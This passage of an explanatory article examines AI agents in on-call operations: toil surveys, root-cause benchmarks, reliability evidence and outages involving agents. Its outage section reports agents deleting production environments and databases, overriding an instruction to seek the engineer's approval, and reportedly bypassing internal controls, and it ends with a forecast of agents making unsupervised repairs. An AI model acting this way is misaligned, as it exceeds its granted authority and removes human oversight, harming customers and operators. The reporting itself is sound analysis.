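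Engineers need instructions for these failures as well. GitLab's *AI Gateway* runbook explains how to move features such as chat and code generation from Google's AI platform to Amazon's during an incident by editing a setting that lists the models for each feature. That runbook is for GitLab's product, but a team whose operations agent relies on one provider would need something similar. Tauschek recommends keeping runbooks on infrastructure that doesn't share the failed dependency. D'Antonio and Xie add that engineers should be able to do everything the agent can, with the steps written in the runbook. Otherwise the runbook might only tell engineers to ask the agent, which wouldn't be available during the outage.

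### What surveys say about toil

Determining whether engineers end up with less operational work requires good time records, but most of the available figures come from surveys in which people estimate their own time. Companies that sell monitoring software run the best-known of these surveys.

Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2025* (2025) surveyed 301 people in July and August 2024. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the field many on-call engineers work in.) Respondents spent a median of 30% of their time on operations, up from 25% a year earlier. Catchpoint's press release called this a rise in toil, but operations also includes work that leaves a lasting improvement.

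Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026) draws on 418 responses from July and August 2025. The median answer to "Around what percent of your work, on average, is toil?" was 34%, and the middle half of answers ran from 20% to 50%. Catchpoint gives the previous year's median for toil as 20%. The figures of 25% and 30% are for operations rather than toil, so they do not form a trend with the 34%.

The jump from 20% to 34% in one year is large enough to raise doubts about whether the two years' respondents were comparable. Bots and spammers also flooded the first version of the 2026 survey. Catchpoint discarded some responses, relaunched the survey and found that the percentages in the two sets were often within three or four points of each other. This is somewhat reassuring about the bots, but it doesn't show that the sample was comparable with the previous year's.

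Even if toil has really risen, that wouldn't show that AI caused the rise. Laura de Vesine, an engineer who comments in the 2025 edition, suspects that supervising unreliable AI adds work, but also blames cost-cutting that leaves teams no time to improve their operations. Total toil could also rise even if AI reduced the toil in each release. If AI cut the toil per release by 30% and the team then released twice as often, total toil would rise by 40%. To separate these causes, researchers would need to follow the same teams over time and compare early adopters of agents with later ones.

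In the 2026 survey, 49% of people whose organisations had adopted AI said it had reduced toil in their organisation, 35% saw no change and 16% said it had increased toil. But only 38% of engineers without management duties reported a reduction, compared with 60% of directors. These engineers made up a quarter of the sample, so the overall figure is weighted towards managers' views. The question also covered every use of AI, including coding assistants, and the answers predate many of today's operations agents.

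Dynatrace, another monitoring company, surveyed more than 900 leaders for *The State of SRE and Platform Engineering 2026* (2026). In a summary, *AI is changing the reliability game for SREs*, it reports that 67% of respondents in reliability engineering are now responsible for monitoring AI models. It says toil has often shifted to validating AI output and supervising automated decisions, but doesn't say how many hours this takes. Dynatrace sells tools for that kind of monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

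These surveys do not show whether agents reduce night-time alerts. Malhotra credits Claude with handling after-hours disruptions but gives no count of pages before and after, and the message about the missing tests still reached Malhotra at 10 p.m. Palcuie's nights are fairly quiet because the London team hands over to the American West Coast at 6 p.m. Counting how often each engineer is woken per month would be more useful than another estimate of toil.

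### Who answers for the service, and who does the work

The more authority an agent has, the fewer decisions the on-call engineer makes. If the agent acts alone, the engineer may make none, because someone else set its limits months earlier. But D'Antonio and Xie say that people will inevitably be held accountable for the results.

In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of software professionals, one theme was that AI reduced their ownership and control of technical work while they remained responsible for it. Participants in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) treated AI output as provisional and said that engineers remained responsible for its consequences. Neither study is specifically about on-call work, where an engineer may have only minutes to check a fix.

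Anthropic requires a named human owner for every code change and an approval before it merges. This makes it clear who is responsible for a fix, but not who is responsible when Claude follows a bad paging rule and doesn't page the engineer. It seems fairer to hold the people who wrote the rule responsible than the engineer who never got the page. Malhotra's separate agent for gradually releasing features uses Malhotra's own permissions, so its actions could look like Malhotra's unless the logs show which of them acted. Malik says companies still need to define who is accountable for an agent's decisions, and that technical controls alone can't settle it.

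There is little first-hand evidence on staffing, and it doesn't show agents replacing on-call engineers. Malik describes engineers moving from reactive work to improving systems and solving unfamiliar problems, but gives no staff numbers. Palcuie said in the talk that Claude could not take over the on-call rotation, and cited the team's hiring as evidence. The team was about a year old and was recruiting in London, Dublin and the United States. But a company growing as fast as Anthropic might need more reliability engineers even if its agents were saving each of them a lot of work. Malhotra says Anthropic's software engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and all of that code has to be tested, deployed and kept running.

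## How often are the agents right, and do services become more reliable?

An agent must identify the cause of a failure to draft a good fix or page the engineer at the right moment. Researchers test this with benchmarks in which the agent gets telemetry from failures and has to find their causes. The researchers already know the causes, usually because someone broke the system on purpose. Recent results range from about 20% to 100%, largely because the tasks differ between benchmarks.

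### The right service for the wrong reason

*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 failures, each started by a deliberately injected fault. Earlier datasets recorded only the cause of each failure, but this one also records the path from the cause to the symptom. Fang and colleagues could trace that path forward because they knew where each fault started. For the shop's slow checkout, the path would run from the release to the full cache, then to slow payment calls, repeated requests and abandoned orders.

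Across 11 leading models, the agents named at least one service that was at fault in an average of 76.0% of cases. In 61.5%, they also linked that service to the symptom by a verified path. They named exactly the right set of causes in only 20.7%.

In roughly one in five cases where an agent identified a correct service, it failed to show how that service had caused the problem. This matters because the explanation determines the repair. Suppose the shop's agent correctly identifies the payment service but attributes the problem to too few servers. The engineer adds some, checkout speeds up, and the new servers' caches start to fill.

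The 20.7% figure is less alarming than it looks, because an engineer could probably still use some answers that fail the exact test, such as one that correctly named the payment service but also wrongly named checkout.

*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) studies where investigations go wrong, using 5,000 of them from ten combinations of agent software and model. Even when the agent found the right location, it often missed links between the affected services. Failed agents were more likely than successful ones to stray from the services that the fault had reached, or to retrieve the decisive evidence without using it. An engineer reading the agent's queries might notice the unused evidence, since it is already on the screen. The researchers also built a prototype to guard against the common errors, and it raised accuracy in all 14 set-ups they tried, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points.

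An agent can also invent a cause. ORCA-bench tests for this with 1,079 on-call tasks, graded by difficulty, on a live system where coding agents can read the source code as well as the telemetry. Zhao and colleagues report that agents invented causes in up to 40% of cases. That figure is the worst result, not a typical rate, and all the tasks come from one test system. Access to source code changed the results on every measure, which suggests that a company's own rate would depend a lot on what it lets the agent read. An invented cause can be worse than no answer, because someone has to disprove it while the service is down.

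### The newest scores

The original OpenRCA benchmark, from 2025, had 335 failures and more than 68 GB of telemetry, and the best agent solved 11.34% of the failures. In February 2026, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) reran that agent with five other models. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 12.5% overall, but 19.9% of the failures at a bank and only 6.1% at an online market. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) warn in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* that a lead in a pooled score like this one may hold on some systems and not on others.

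Those scores are now out of date. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports results on 90 cases from eight datasets, including both versions of OpenRCA. The *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses 59 tasks based on snapshots of Kubernetes failures. *RCA Bench* (2026) has 36 scenarios and comes from Edge Delta, which sells AI agents for this kind of work.

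| Test | What the agent has to name | Best results in October or November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | A true cause, as its first answer | 88.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, 86.7% for its GPT-6 Astra |
| Artificial Analysis | Every cause, with a lower score for each wrong suspect | 56.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 55.6% for Step 5 Preview, 52.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Edge Delta | The exact code change, or "none" if no change was to blame | 100% for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon |

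The 88.9% is for naming a component, so it should be compared with Fang and colleagues' 76.0%. Bi and colleagues did not score the path. They also screened their cases and kept only 348 of the 542 they examined. They rejected 69 because the system was already misbehaving before the fault, 56 because the telemetry held no evidence of the fault, and others because several faults overlapped. Screening is reasonable when comparing methods, but on-call engineers also have to handle incidents like the ones rejected.

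The paper's main finding is that simple set-ups that left the reasoning to the model did better than agents whose software fixed some of the steps in advance. On three cheaper models, the simple set-ups averaged between 65% and 77%, while five published agents with some fixed steps averaged between 16% and 53%. The best method without a language model scored 39%.

In one case, following a script led an agent to the wrong diagnosis. A shop's inventory service became unreachable, and it logged no errors because calls stopped reaching it. The cart service, which depended on it, logged hundreds of refused connections. Agents that could search freely found those log lines and identified the inventory service as the cause. An agent called Flow-of-Action selected a procedure that doesn't include reading logs, and it blamed the cart service.

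Flow-of-Action had found the opposite in 2025. According to Zhao and colleagues, it reported 64.01% accuracy with written procedures and 35.50% without. But its alerts included the type of fault, which the software used to pick the right procedure. Bi and colleagues withheld the fault type because it would give away the answer. They suggest offering procedures to the model as optional guidance, though they didn't test that. Amazon's agent sounds closer to this than to a fixed script, because it opens a matching playbook but chooses each query based on the last result.

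An agent may also give different answers when it is run more than once on the same incident. Bi and colleagues ran some set-ups three times. With the cheap model GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's coding agent Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76%, and it got about a third of cases right in some runs and wrong in others. With GPT-6.1 Sol, only 7% to 8% of cases varied in this way.

This makes the stronger model more dependable but its mistakes harder to detect. An engineer using Luna could run the investigation twice and become suspicious if the answers disagreed. Most of Sol's errors are on cases it got wrong in all three runs, so when Sol is wrong, repeating the investigation would usually produce the same wrong answer. Asking a model from another company, as Amazon's system does when a judgment is ambiguous, might help more.

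The 56.2% score on ITBench-AA was calculated under a much harsher rule. If a failure has two causes and the agent names only one, it scores zero. If it names both but also names a component that wasn't a cause, it scores two thirds. The top score in the launch article, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), was 47%, from Claude Opus 4.7. The best result therefore rose by about nine points between May and late November.

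Longer investigations did not produce better answers at the launch. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Models that kept looking tended to name more suspected causes, and each wrong one lowered their score. Some of these were the tools the testers had used to inject the fault. Penalising this seems harsh, and production incidents rarely have such a tool to find. The other common mistake, naming services that failed at the same time but did not cause the incident, would waste an engineer's time.

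Edge Delta's test is the closest to the shop's incident. In one scenario, a memory leak crashes a service long after the release that caused it. The testers often add an unrelated release just before the alert, and a diagnosis that blames that release scores zero, however good the rest of it is. In another scenario, the damage appears about 40 hours after the change that caused it. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon got all 108 trials right, three for each scenario.

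In eight of the scenarios, no code change caused the problem. The cause might be an expired certificate or a rush of customers during a sale, and the right answer is "none". The two top models never blamed a code change in these scenarios, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 29% right. The tendency to blame a code change wrongly therefore varies widely between models, and a company that switches to a cheaper model may see more of these errors. But the eight scenarios make only 24 trials, and a model that made this error 5% of the time would still have about a 29% chance of making none in 24 independent trials.

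### Fast at finding evidence, weaker at interpreting it

Palcuie, the Anthropic engineer who consults Claude before checking the dashboards, complains that some benchmarks give the model a neatly defined problem, unlike a real page at 3 a.m. *ARFBench* (2026) is a little more realistic because it asks models about telemetry from real incidents, including how one metric relates to another. But answering a question about a given graph is still easier than working out which graph to open.

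In the March 2026 talk, Palcuie splits incident response into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a scheme devised for fighter pilots, and calls Claude superhuman at observing. During one incident, Palcuie was reading two pages of logs when a colleague, who had joined two or three months earlier and was not yet trained for on-call work, had Claude read the same logs. Claude gave the colleague the file and line number of the crash before Palcuie had finished reading.

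Orienting means working out what the evidence means, and Palcuie trusts Claude much less with this. For example, Claude kept diagnosing the lost cache as a capacity shortage. Palcuie recognises the pattern from past outages and would try to salvage the cache, but says a new team member would immediately be persuaded that the service needed more servers. New team members, who gain the most from Claude's speed with logs, are therefore also the least able to notice this kind of mistake.

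Newer models may make this mistake less often, and Edge Delta's planted releases test something similar. Palcuie's method doesn't depend on whether they do. When Claude names a recent change as the root cause, Palcuie treats the answer as one of perhaps three possibilities. If the change is easy to roll back, the engineer does so and checks whether the errors fall.

Rolling back the latest release is an experiment, so it can distinguish cause from correlation, which looking at a graph cannot do. The result can still be misleading, because a rollback usually restarts the program too, and a restart would empty the shop's full cache whether or not the release caused the problem. The engineer would have to watch memory for hours to be sure.

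### Do the services recover?

A correct diagnosis helps customers only if it leads to a repair that works. Zhao and colleagues checked how far researchers had tested such repairs in 22 systems that use language models. In the tests, fourteen systems gave advice, six investigated with read-only access, and two made changes alone within fixed limits. Researchers had not tested any of the systems making changes under human supervision.

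The audit has no tested example of supervised changes, which are the most cautious way to let an agent change production systems and the approach Microsoft recommends for production incidents. Zhao and colleagues examined published research up to August 2026 and left out pure marketing, so the audit would miss any comparisons that companies such as Google and Microsoft may have made privately.

The audit also grades the evidence behind each system.

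| Grade | Type of test | What a good result establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | None, only a design | The design is feasible | Left out of the audit |
| E1 | Benchmarks and injected faults | The system does better than others on those faults | STRATUS |
| E2 | Records of real past incidents | It copes with realistic data, with the benefit of hindsight | Suggested causes for over 40,000 Microsoft incidents |
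| E3 | Deployment or a user study | People use it | Nissist |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in production | It improves recovery, with known side effects | Narya |

Twelve of the 22 systems reached E3, mostly for advice or investigation. Engineers used these systems, which is some evidence of value, but people also use tools that don't shorten outages.

Neither of the two systems that act alone reached E4. Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS, which undoes bad repairs, only on simulated failures. Nissist carries out steps from troubleshooting guides and hands the rest to engineers. The evidence for it comes from a small study with on-call engineers.

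To reach E4, a company would have to let the agent repair some real incidents, handle comparable ones another way, and count the harm as well as the successes. Zhao and colleagues point out that this exposes production to the errors the test is meant to measure. They recommend starting in shadow mode, where the agent investigates live incidents but changes nothing, and then allowing a few reversible actions on a small scale. In shadow mode, a company can check whether the agent would have chosen the right repair, but not what that repair would have done to the service.

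Bilal and colleagues reach much the same view from a wider review of 185 sources. They find fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less for agents that change configurations or act alone.

The only E4 result in Zhao and colleagues' review is for Narya, a Microsoft system that predates today's agents and doesn't use a language model. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes how Narya predicts machine failures in the Azure cloud and acts before they happen, to avoid interrupting virtual machines, the software-based computers that customers rent. Narya ran experiments in production to learn which action worked best and, according to Microsoft, adjusts its strategy based on the measured effects of its actions.

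Over 15 months, Narya reduced interruptions by an average of 26% compared with the fixed strategy it replaced. That strategy was also automated, so the result doesn't compare automation with on-call engineers. Microsoft has since built Narya into a larger system, which began operating in 2024. According to Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, that system has further cut reboots by more than 36%.

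Narya was much easier to test than an AI operations agent would be. Azure has a vast number of similar machines, Narya chooses from a short list of actions, and interruptions are easy to count. An ordinary company's incidents are few and varied. Suppose a company divides its services into two groups that would each normally have 50 incidents a year, and gives one group an agent that prevents 26% of them. The expected counts would be 50 and 37. But even if the agent had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, in about one year out of five. The company would need several years of data to be confident that the agent helped, and by then it would probably have changed the model many times.

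### Faster than what?

Companies that sell agents have published many claims about speed. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, reports in *A tale of two incident responses* (2026) that its AI assistant found a root cause 3.5 times faster than its on-call team. The figure comes from one incident, in which a database query written by AI and reviewed by people overloaded the production databases. The assistant flagged the part of the product responsible after 8 minutes, and the engineers reached the same conclusion after 28.

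The comparison is fair in one respect, since both sides worked on the same incident at the same time. But one incident, chosen for a blog post after the assistant had beaten the engineers to the cause, can't show how often the assistant would do so. Unlike the assistant, the engineers also had to keep services running while they looked for the cause. They reverted releases and restarted affected clusters, and they spent most of their time deciding whether their own release was responsible.

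The 3.5 figure also covers only diagnosis. If the whole incident lasted 60 minutes, including the time to notice it, repair it and check that the repair worked, saving 20 minutes of diagnosis would cut the total to 40 and make recovery 1.5 times as fast. This assumes that the engineers would have accepted the assistant's answer at once. If they had spent 10 minutes checking it, they would have saved only 10 minutes.

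Amazon's and Anthropic's figures of about 14 minutes for a first diagnosis are even harder to judge, because neither company reports how long an engineer takes to diagnose the same incidents.

A company could instead compare its average recovery time before and after adopting an agent, but that average is easily distorted by accident. Suppose a team has ten one-hour outages a quarter. It then installs an agent that also opens incidents for ten minor alerts a quarter and closes each one in two minutes. The average drops from 60 minutes to 31, even though customers have the same outages as before.

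A more convincing test would randomly assign similar incidents to engineers with and without the agent. It would measure the time from the first harm to customers until the service met its target again and the queues had cleared, and it would count failed repairs.

### More changes, more chances to fail

Even a real gain in recovery time might not make a service more reliable, because AI also helps developers change it more often. A rough measure of the harm from changes is:

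minutes of disruption = number of changes × share that fail × average minutes to recover

A hypothetical company mak 1,000 changes a year. If 2% of them fail and each failure takes 60 minutes to fix, it has 20 failures and 1,200 minutes of disruption. After adopting AI throughout, the company makes 2,000 changes a year, 1.5% of them fail, and each failure takes 40 minutes to fix. It now has 30 failures and the same 1,200 minutes of disruption.

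The failure rate and recovery time, which a manager would probably look at, have both improved. Customers get twice as many changes but are no better off per year. The on-call engineers have 50% more incidents, which raises their load from 120 hours to 180 at Google's estimate of six hours of work per incident.

Most of the evidence on AI-assisted development suggests that the failure rate rises, whereas the example assumes that it falls. The best-known research comes from DORA, a Google programme that surveys software teams. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), DORA judges a team's stability by its change failure rate (the share of deployments that fail) and its rework rate (the share of deployments that are unplanned responses to production problems). Since 2024, DORA has counted time to restore service as a measure of throughput instead of stability. An agent could therefore help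 a team recover much faster without changing its stability score.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a survey from June and July 2025, when nearly all respondents were using AI. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the result as higher throughput, often with lower stability. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the lower stability to faster development exposing weaknesses later in the process, such as poor automated tests. Teams with loosely connected systems and quick feedback on their changes gain from AI, while teams with tightly connected systems and slow processes see little or no benefit.

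DORA's finding suggests that individual deployments go wrong more often where people use more AI. Both of DORA's stability measures are shares of all deployments, so deploying more often wouldn't by itself make them worse. The survey can't establish that AI is the cause, because a team under pressure to ship might adopt AI eagerly and also skip its tests.

Newer figures are harder to interpret. The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) reports that in a 2026 DORA study on the return from AI investment, the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after adoption. This is a second-hand account, and the number comes from a financial model, so it may be an assumption rather than a measurement.

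Faros, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, gives a much more dramatic figure. Its 2026 report, which uses two years of data from 22,000 developers, found that incidents per pull request had risen by 242.7%. This may be partly because pull requests now contain more code. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which sets out the same findings, reports that pull requests had grown by 51.3% and median time in review had risen by 441%, so reviewers seem to be struggling to keep up. *AI in engineering* (2026), from another vendor, DX, puts AI's share of merged code at more than half.

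The 242.7% is the rise in incidents per pull request, not the growth in outages. Faros also found that each developer merged 16.2% more pull requests. Together, those increases would mean about four times as many incidents per developer, yet 7ynk3r's blog post gives the same per-request figure, to the nearest percent or so, beside a rise in monthly incidents of nearly 60%. The per-request and monthly rises could both be correct if Faros averaged the ratios across teams, since a few small teams with very few pull requests can push up that average. The matching per-request figures also suggest that the blog post and the Faros report share a source, so they probably aren't separate evidence.

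These studies mostly concern AI that writes code, and none of them isolates the effect of an operations agent, but they give a rough idea of how much such an agent would have to achieve. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a year, 5% of them fail, and each failure takes an hour to fix. With AI, the number of changes increases by 16.2% and the failure rate rises to 6%, so the company has about 70 failures a year instead of 50. To keep total disruption the same, it would have to cut the average recovery time from 60 minutes to 43. An agent that saved 20 minutes on every incident would cut it to 40, but engineers would still have about 20 more incidents a year.

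## What do outages involving AI agents show?

Public accounts of a few cases from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to work out, at least in part, how an AI agent came to cause an outage and when an engineer could have stopped it. Failure rates and average recovery times don't show this. The agent was usually a coding tool with access to production rather than an operations agent answering alerts, but an operations agent would need much the same access to repair a service.

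### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, AWS customers in one mainland China region lost access to Cost Explorer, which shows their cloud spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the newspaper's report, engineers had allowed Amazon's coding tool Kiro to make certain changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the resources the system ran on.

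Kiro's exact task isn't public. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two such outages and that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, which suggests that Kiro was attempting a repair. Deleting and rebuilding a broken test environment is a sensible fix because no customer depends on it, but doing the same to a live service leaves customers without it until the rebuild finishes.

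A change like this would normally need two approvals. By default, Kiro requests authorisation before acting, according to Amazon's statement in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. A second engineer would usually have to approve the change too. But the Financial Times reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineer in this case didn't need a second person's approval. It is unclear whether the engineer had turned off Kiro's authorisation requests or approved the deletion.

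Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

| Point | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro's part | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | The involvement of AI tools was a coincidence |
| Cause | Engineers let an agent act without a second approval | An engineer had broader permissions than expected |
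| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| A second outage | It involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools | It happened elsewhere in Amazon, outside AWS |

Both sides therefore agree that Cost Explorer failed, that an AI tool was involved and that somebody had too much access. An Amazon spokesperson's statement to GeekWire disputed where the second outage happened, but not that it happened.

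The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. The misconfigured role made the deletion possible, and if the newspaper's sources are right, it happened because Kiro chose to do it. Amazon is surely right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but its reply doesn't address whether a person would have done so.

The harm was small. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption and that its computing, storage and database services kept working. Afterwards it made peer review mandatory for production access and trained staff. But there is no public timeline of the recovery, so outsiders can't tell whether Amazon spent the 13 hours working out what Kiro had done or just rebuilding. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives only an approximate date, December 15.

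### A bad week for Amazon's shop

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week. During one, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Amazon blamed that outage on "a software code deployment" (Fortune, 2026).

Amazon says only one of the week's incidents involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that its systems let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.

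If that account is right, the tool contributed to an outage with only the lowest level of authority, which is to give advice. The engineer made the change, so the tool needed no permission to change anything. The engineer could have checked the advice first, but the tool may have made it harder to notice that its source was out of date. Someone who opens an old wiki page can see when a colleague last edited it, and might recognise the name of a system the company has since retired. An AI tool's summary of the same page can read as if it were current.

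Amazon hasn't said how much harm the wiki incident did. *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, a summary of reporting by Business Insider, describes a March 2 incident in which customers saw wrong delivery times in their carts and Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders. An internal review named Amazon's AI tool Q as a primary contributor. The two are probably the same incident, since Amazon counts only one incident involving AI that week, but neither account confirms it.

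Whether these incidents were part of a longer pattern is also disputed. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that CNBC and the Financial Times saw an internal Amazon document that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss the outages. Outsiders can't tell whether Amazon was correcting a mistake or avoiding embarrassment.

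Accounts of what Amazon changed also conflict. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the store's technology, reportedly planned to have more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, in which engineers must document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. Amazon's denial and NDTV's report could both be accurate if the reset covers every change to those systems, whether or not an engineer used AI.

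More review takes up engineers' time, whether or not it catches more mistakes. According to Roytburg's figures, Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October and January.

### Two deleted databases

Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online course site DataTalks.Club, has been much more open about an outage of his own. He describes it step by step in *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview published by Rootly, which sells incident software.

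Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a second website, and wanted the new site to share some of the first site's infrastructure to save money. Claude advised keeping the projects separate, but Grigorev overruled it. He managed the infrastructure with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform records what it has already created in a state file, which Grigorev had left on an old laptop. Without that file, Terraform's plan listed about a hundred resources to create, although the new site needed only five or six. Grigorev had turned off Claude's permission checks, so it began creating them while he was still taking in the number.

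Grigorev stopped it. He told Claude to delete only the new resources, to leave production alone and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he fetched a zip archive containing the original state file from the old laptop. Claude unpacked the archive into its working folder, so Terraform's record now described the production site. Claude then suggested deleting everything with a single Terraform command, which would be quicker than removing the resources one by one. Grigorev agreed, believing that the record still covered only the new resources.

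The command deleted the production database. It also deleted the nightly backups, because AWS removes a managed database's backups along with the database. Tom's Hardware reports that the database held two and a half years of records. AWS still had a hidden copy, but Grigorev had to upgrade his support plan before he could report the problem, and AWS took 24 hours to make the copy available. He now exports a separate backup every night and has protected the database against deletion.

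A person approved this deletion. Grigorev teaches Terraform, so he knew what the command did, but he didn't know what it would delete. He had the skill and a good mental model but had lost situational awareness. A fresh list of what Terraform was about to delete would have included the production database.

Grigorev blames himself rather than Claude, but he also says that if he had been working by hand, he wouldn't have unpacked the production file into that folder and then run the command. This weakens Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused the Cost Explorer outage. A person and an agent with the same permissions can do the same damage, but it may be more likely when a person approves steps without having carried out the earlier ones.

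In April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database, apparently without asking anyone. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, says that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups with a single request. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

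The agent had been working in staging, a test system, but had a credential that also worked on production. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane emphasized this credential and the design of the hosting company Railway's systems more than the model's decision. Railway let one request delete a storage volume without confirmation, and it kept the backups on the same volume. Abdelwahab's post for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, shows the command, a short deletion request with an access token attached.

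Nobody could have stepped in during those nine seconds. The chance to prevent the deletion came earlier, when someone gave the agent's tools a credential with access to production. PocketOS rebuilt what it could by hand until Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway then extended a policy that delays deletions for 48 hours. A customer who makes the same mistake now has two days to notice it.

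### Stories from other people's incidents

Reed, the incident manager at Chime, has collected anecdotes about AI from engineers who analyse incidents. The companies are anonymous, Reed didn't work on all the incidents, and there are no public records to check the anecdotes against.

In one story, an engineer asked Claude to add some translated text to a program, and to confirm before changing the wording. Claude gave the job to a subagent, a second AI agent working under it. When the subagent finished, Claude approved the work itself instead of asking the engineer, saying that it looked perfect and telling the subagent to commit it. The change caused an incident. Reed points out that a human colleague who had heard "nobody touch the button" generally wouldn't tell someone else to press it.

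In another incident, a company was moving a service from the programming language Java to Go and running both versions. The Go version mishandled an unusual case and left some data without labels. The responders asked an AI tool to translate the relevant Java code into Go and deployed the result. The fix caused a separate incident, even though the translation sounds like an easy task for AI.

The team had used AI because they knew very little Go, so they couldn't review the code properly either. They had also forgotten to ask for tests. Reed guesses that the AI's code made the incident two to three times as long, but acknowledges that this can't be proved. Reed says that if the incident coordinator had known the team was relying on AI, the coordinator would probably have found someone who knew Go. The company may have lost time both because the code was bad and because the coordinator didn't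 know how the team was working.

In a third story, a workplace AI assistant interrupted an incident discussion on Slack, unprompted, to announce that two people were away and would be back soon. The interruption did little harm, but it distracted people who were trying to restore a service.

### Hochstein's forecast

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, expects worse incidents than any of these. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) responds to Boris Tane, who founded a company on the idea that AI agents should answer alerts first. Tane would have an agent gather the evidence and page a person only for problems it can't solve.

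Hochstein argues that operations work is a form of control, because engineers keep acting to hold a system in a healthy state. An agent that does this work is therefore an automatic control system. Ashby's Law holds that a controller must be more complex to handle more kinds of situation. AI agents might work because they are complex enough to handle a great many. But their complexity also makes them hard to reason about, which engineers have to do when an agent can't handle a situation. Hochstein thinks that unexpected behaviour by complex control systems contributes to the worst failures, and cites the crashes of Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX.

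He also argues that agents can pursue a goal in ways that no colleague would. He cites a talk by OpenAI about agents that exploited unknown security flaws to get around internal controls. He doesn't expect better models to solve this, because they may become more complex without becoming more like people.

The incident he predicts starts with a fault that is too difficult for the agents to fix. They try to repair it anyway, without calling a person, and make it worse. Engineers arrive after several failed attempts and have to understand both the original fault and the agents' changes, perhaps while the agents are still making more. The hidden failures Bainbridge describes and Reed's account of arriving after automation has acted are milder versions of this.

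The public cases support parts of the forecast. In Reed's story about Go, the AI's repair created a second problem, and the responders couldn't understand the code. Claude gave approval on the engineer's behalf, which a colleague would find strange. Grigorev lost his database during the clean-up of an earlier mistake, after the agent had changed something he didn't know about.

But people directed the work in those three cases, and no agent repeatedly tried to fix a live service by itself. Claude stopped when Grigorev told it to. Most of the damage was also of a familiar kind. Engineers were deleting the wrong database and following outdated instructions long before they had AI agents, and they know how to look for both.

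The Cost Explorer outage might fit better, since engineers reportedly let Kiro resolve an issue alone and the attempt took down the service. This can't be confirmed because Amazon has not published what Kiro tried, when a person stepped in or how long that person took to work out what had changed.

The lack of an example is weak evidence against Hochstein's forecast, because his scenario requires agents that can change production without approval, and few companies have described using such agents for serious incidents. The Amazon agent that Somarouthu describes, for instance, can't restart or scale anything in its team's AWS accounts, so it could mislead an engineer but couldn't compete with one for control. The forecast will be easier to test as companies give agents more authority.

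### Why a list of outages gives no failure rate

Calculating how often agents cause outages requires counting all the changes they make, including the successful ones, which news stories rarely cover. Counting only news stories about outages can make the safer option look more dangerous.

Suppose that in one year agents make 1,000 production changes and cause 10 outages, while people make 10,000 changes and cause 200. The outage rate is 1% per change for agents and 2% for people. Outages caused by AI agents are newsworthy, so suppose also that journalists report half of them but only 1% of those caused by people. The public would then read about five outages caused by agents and two caused by people.

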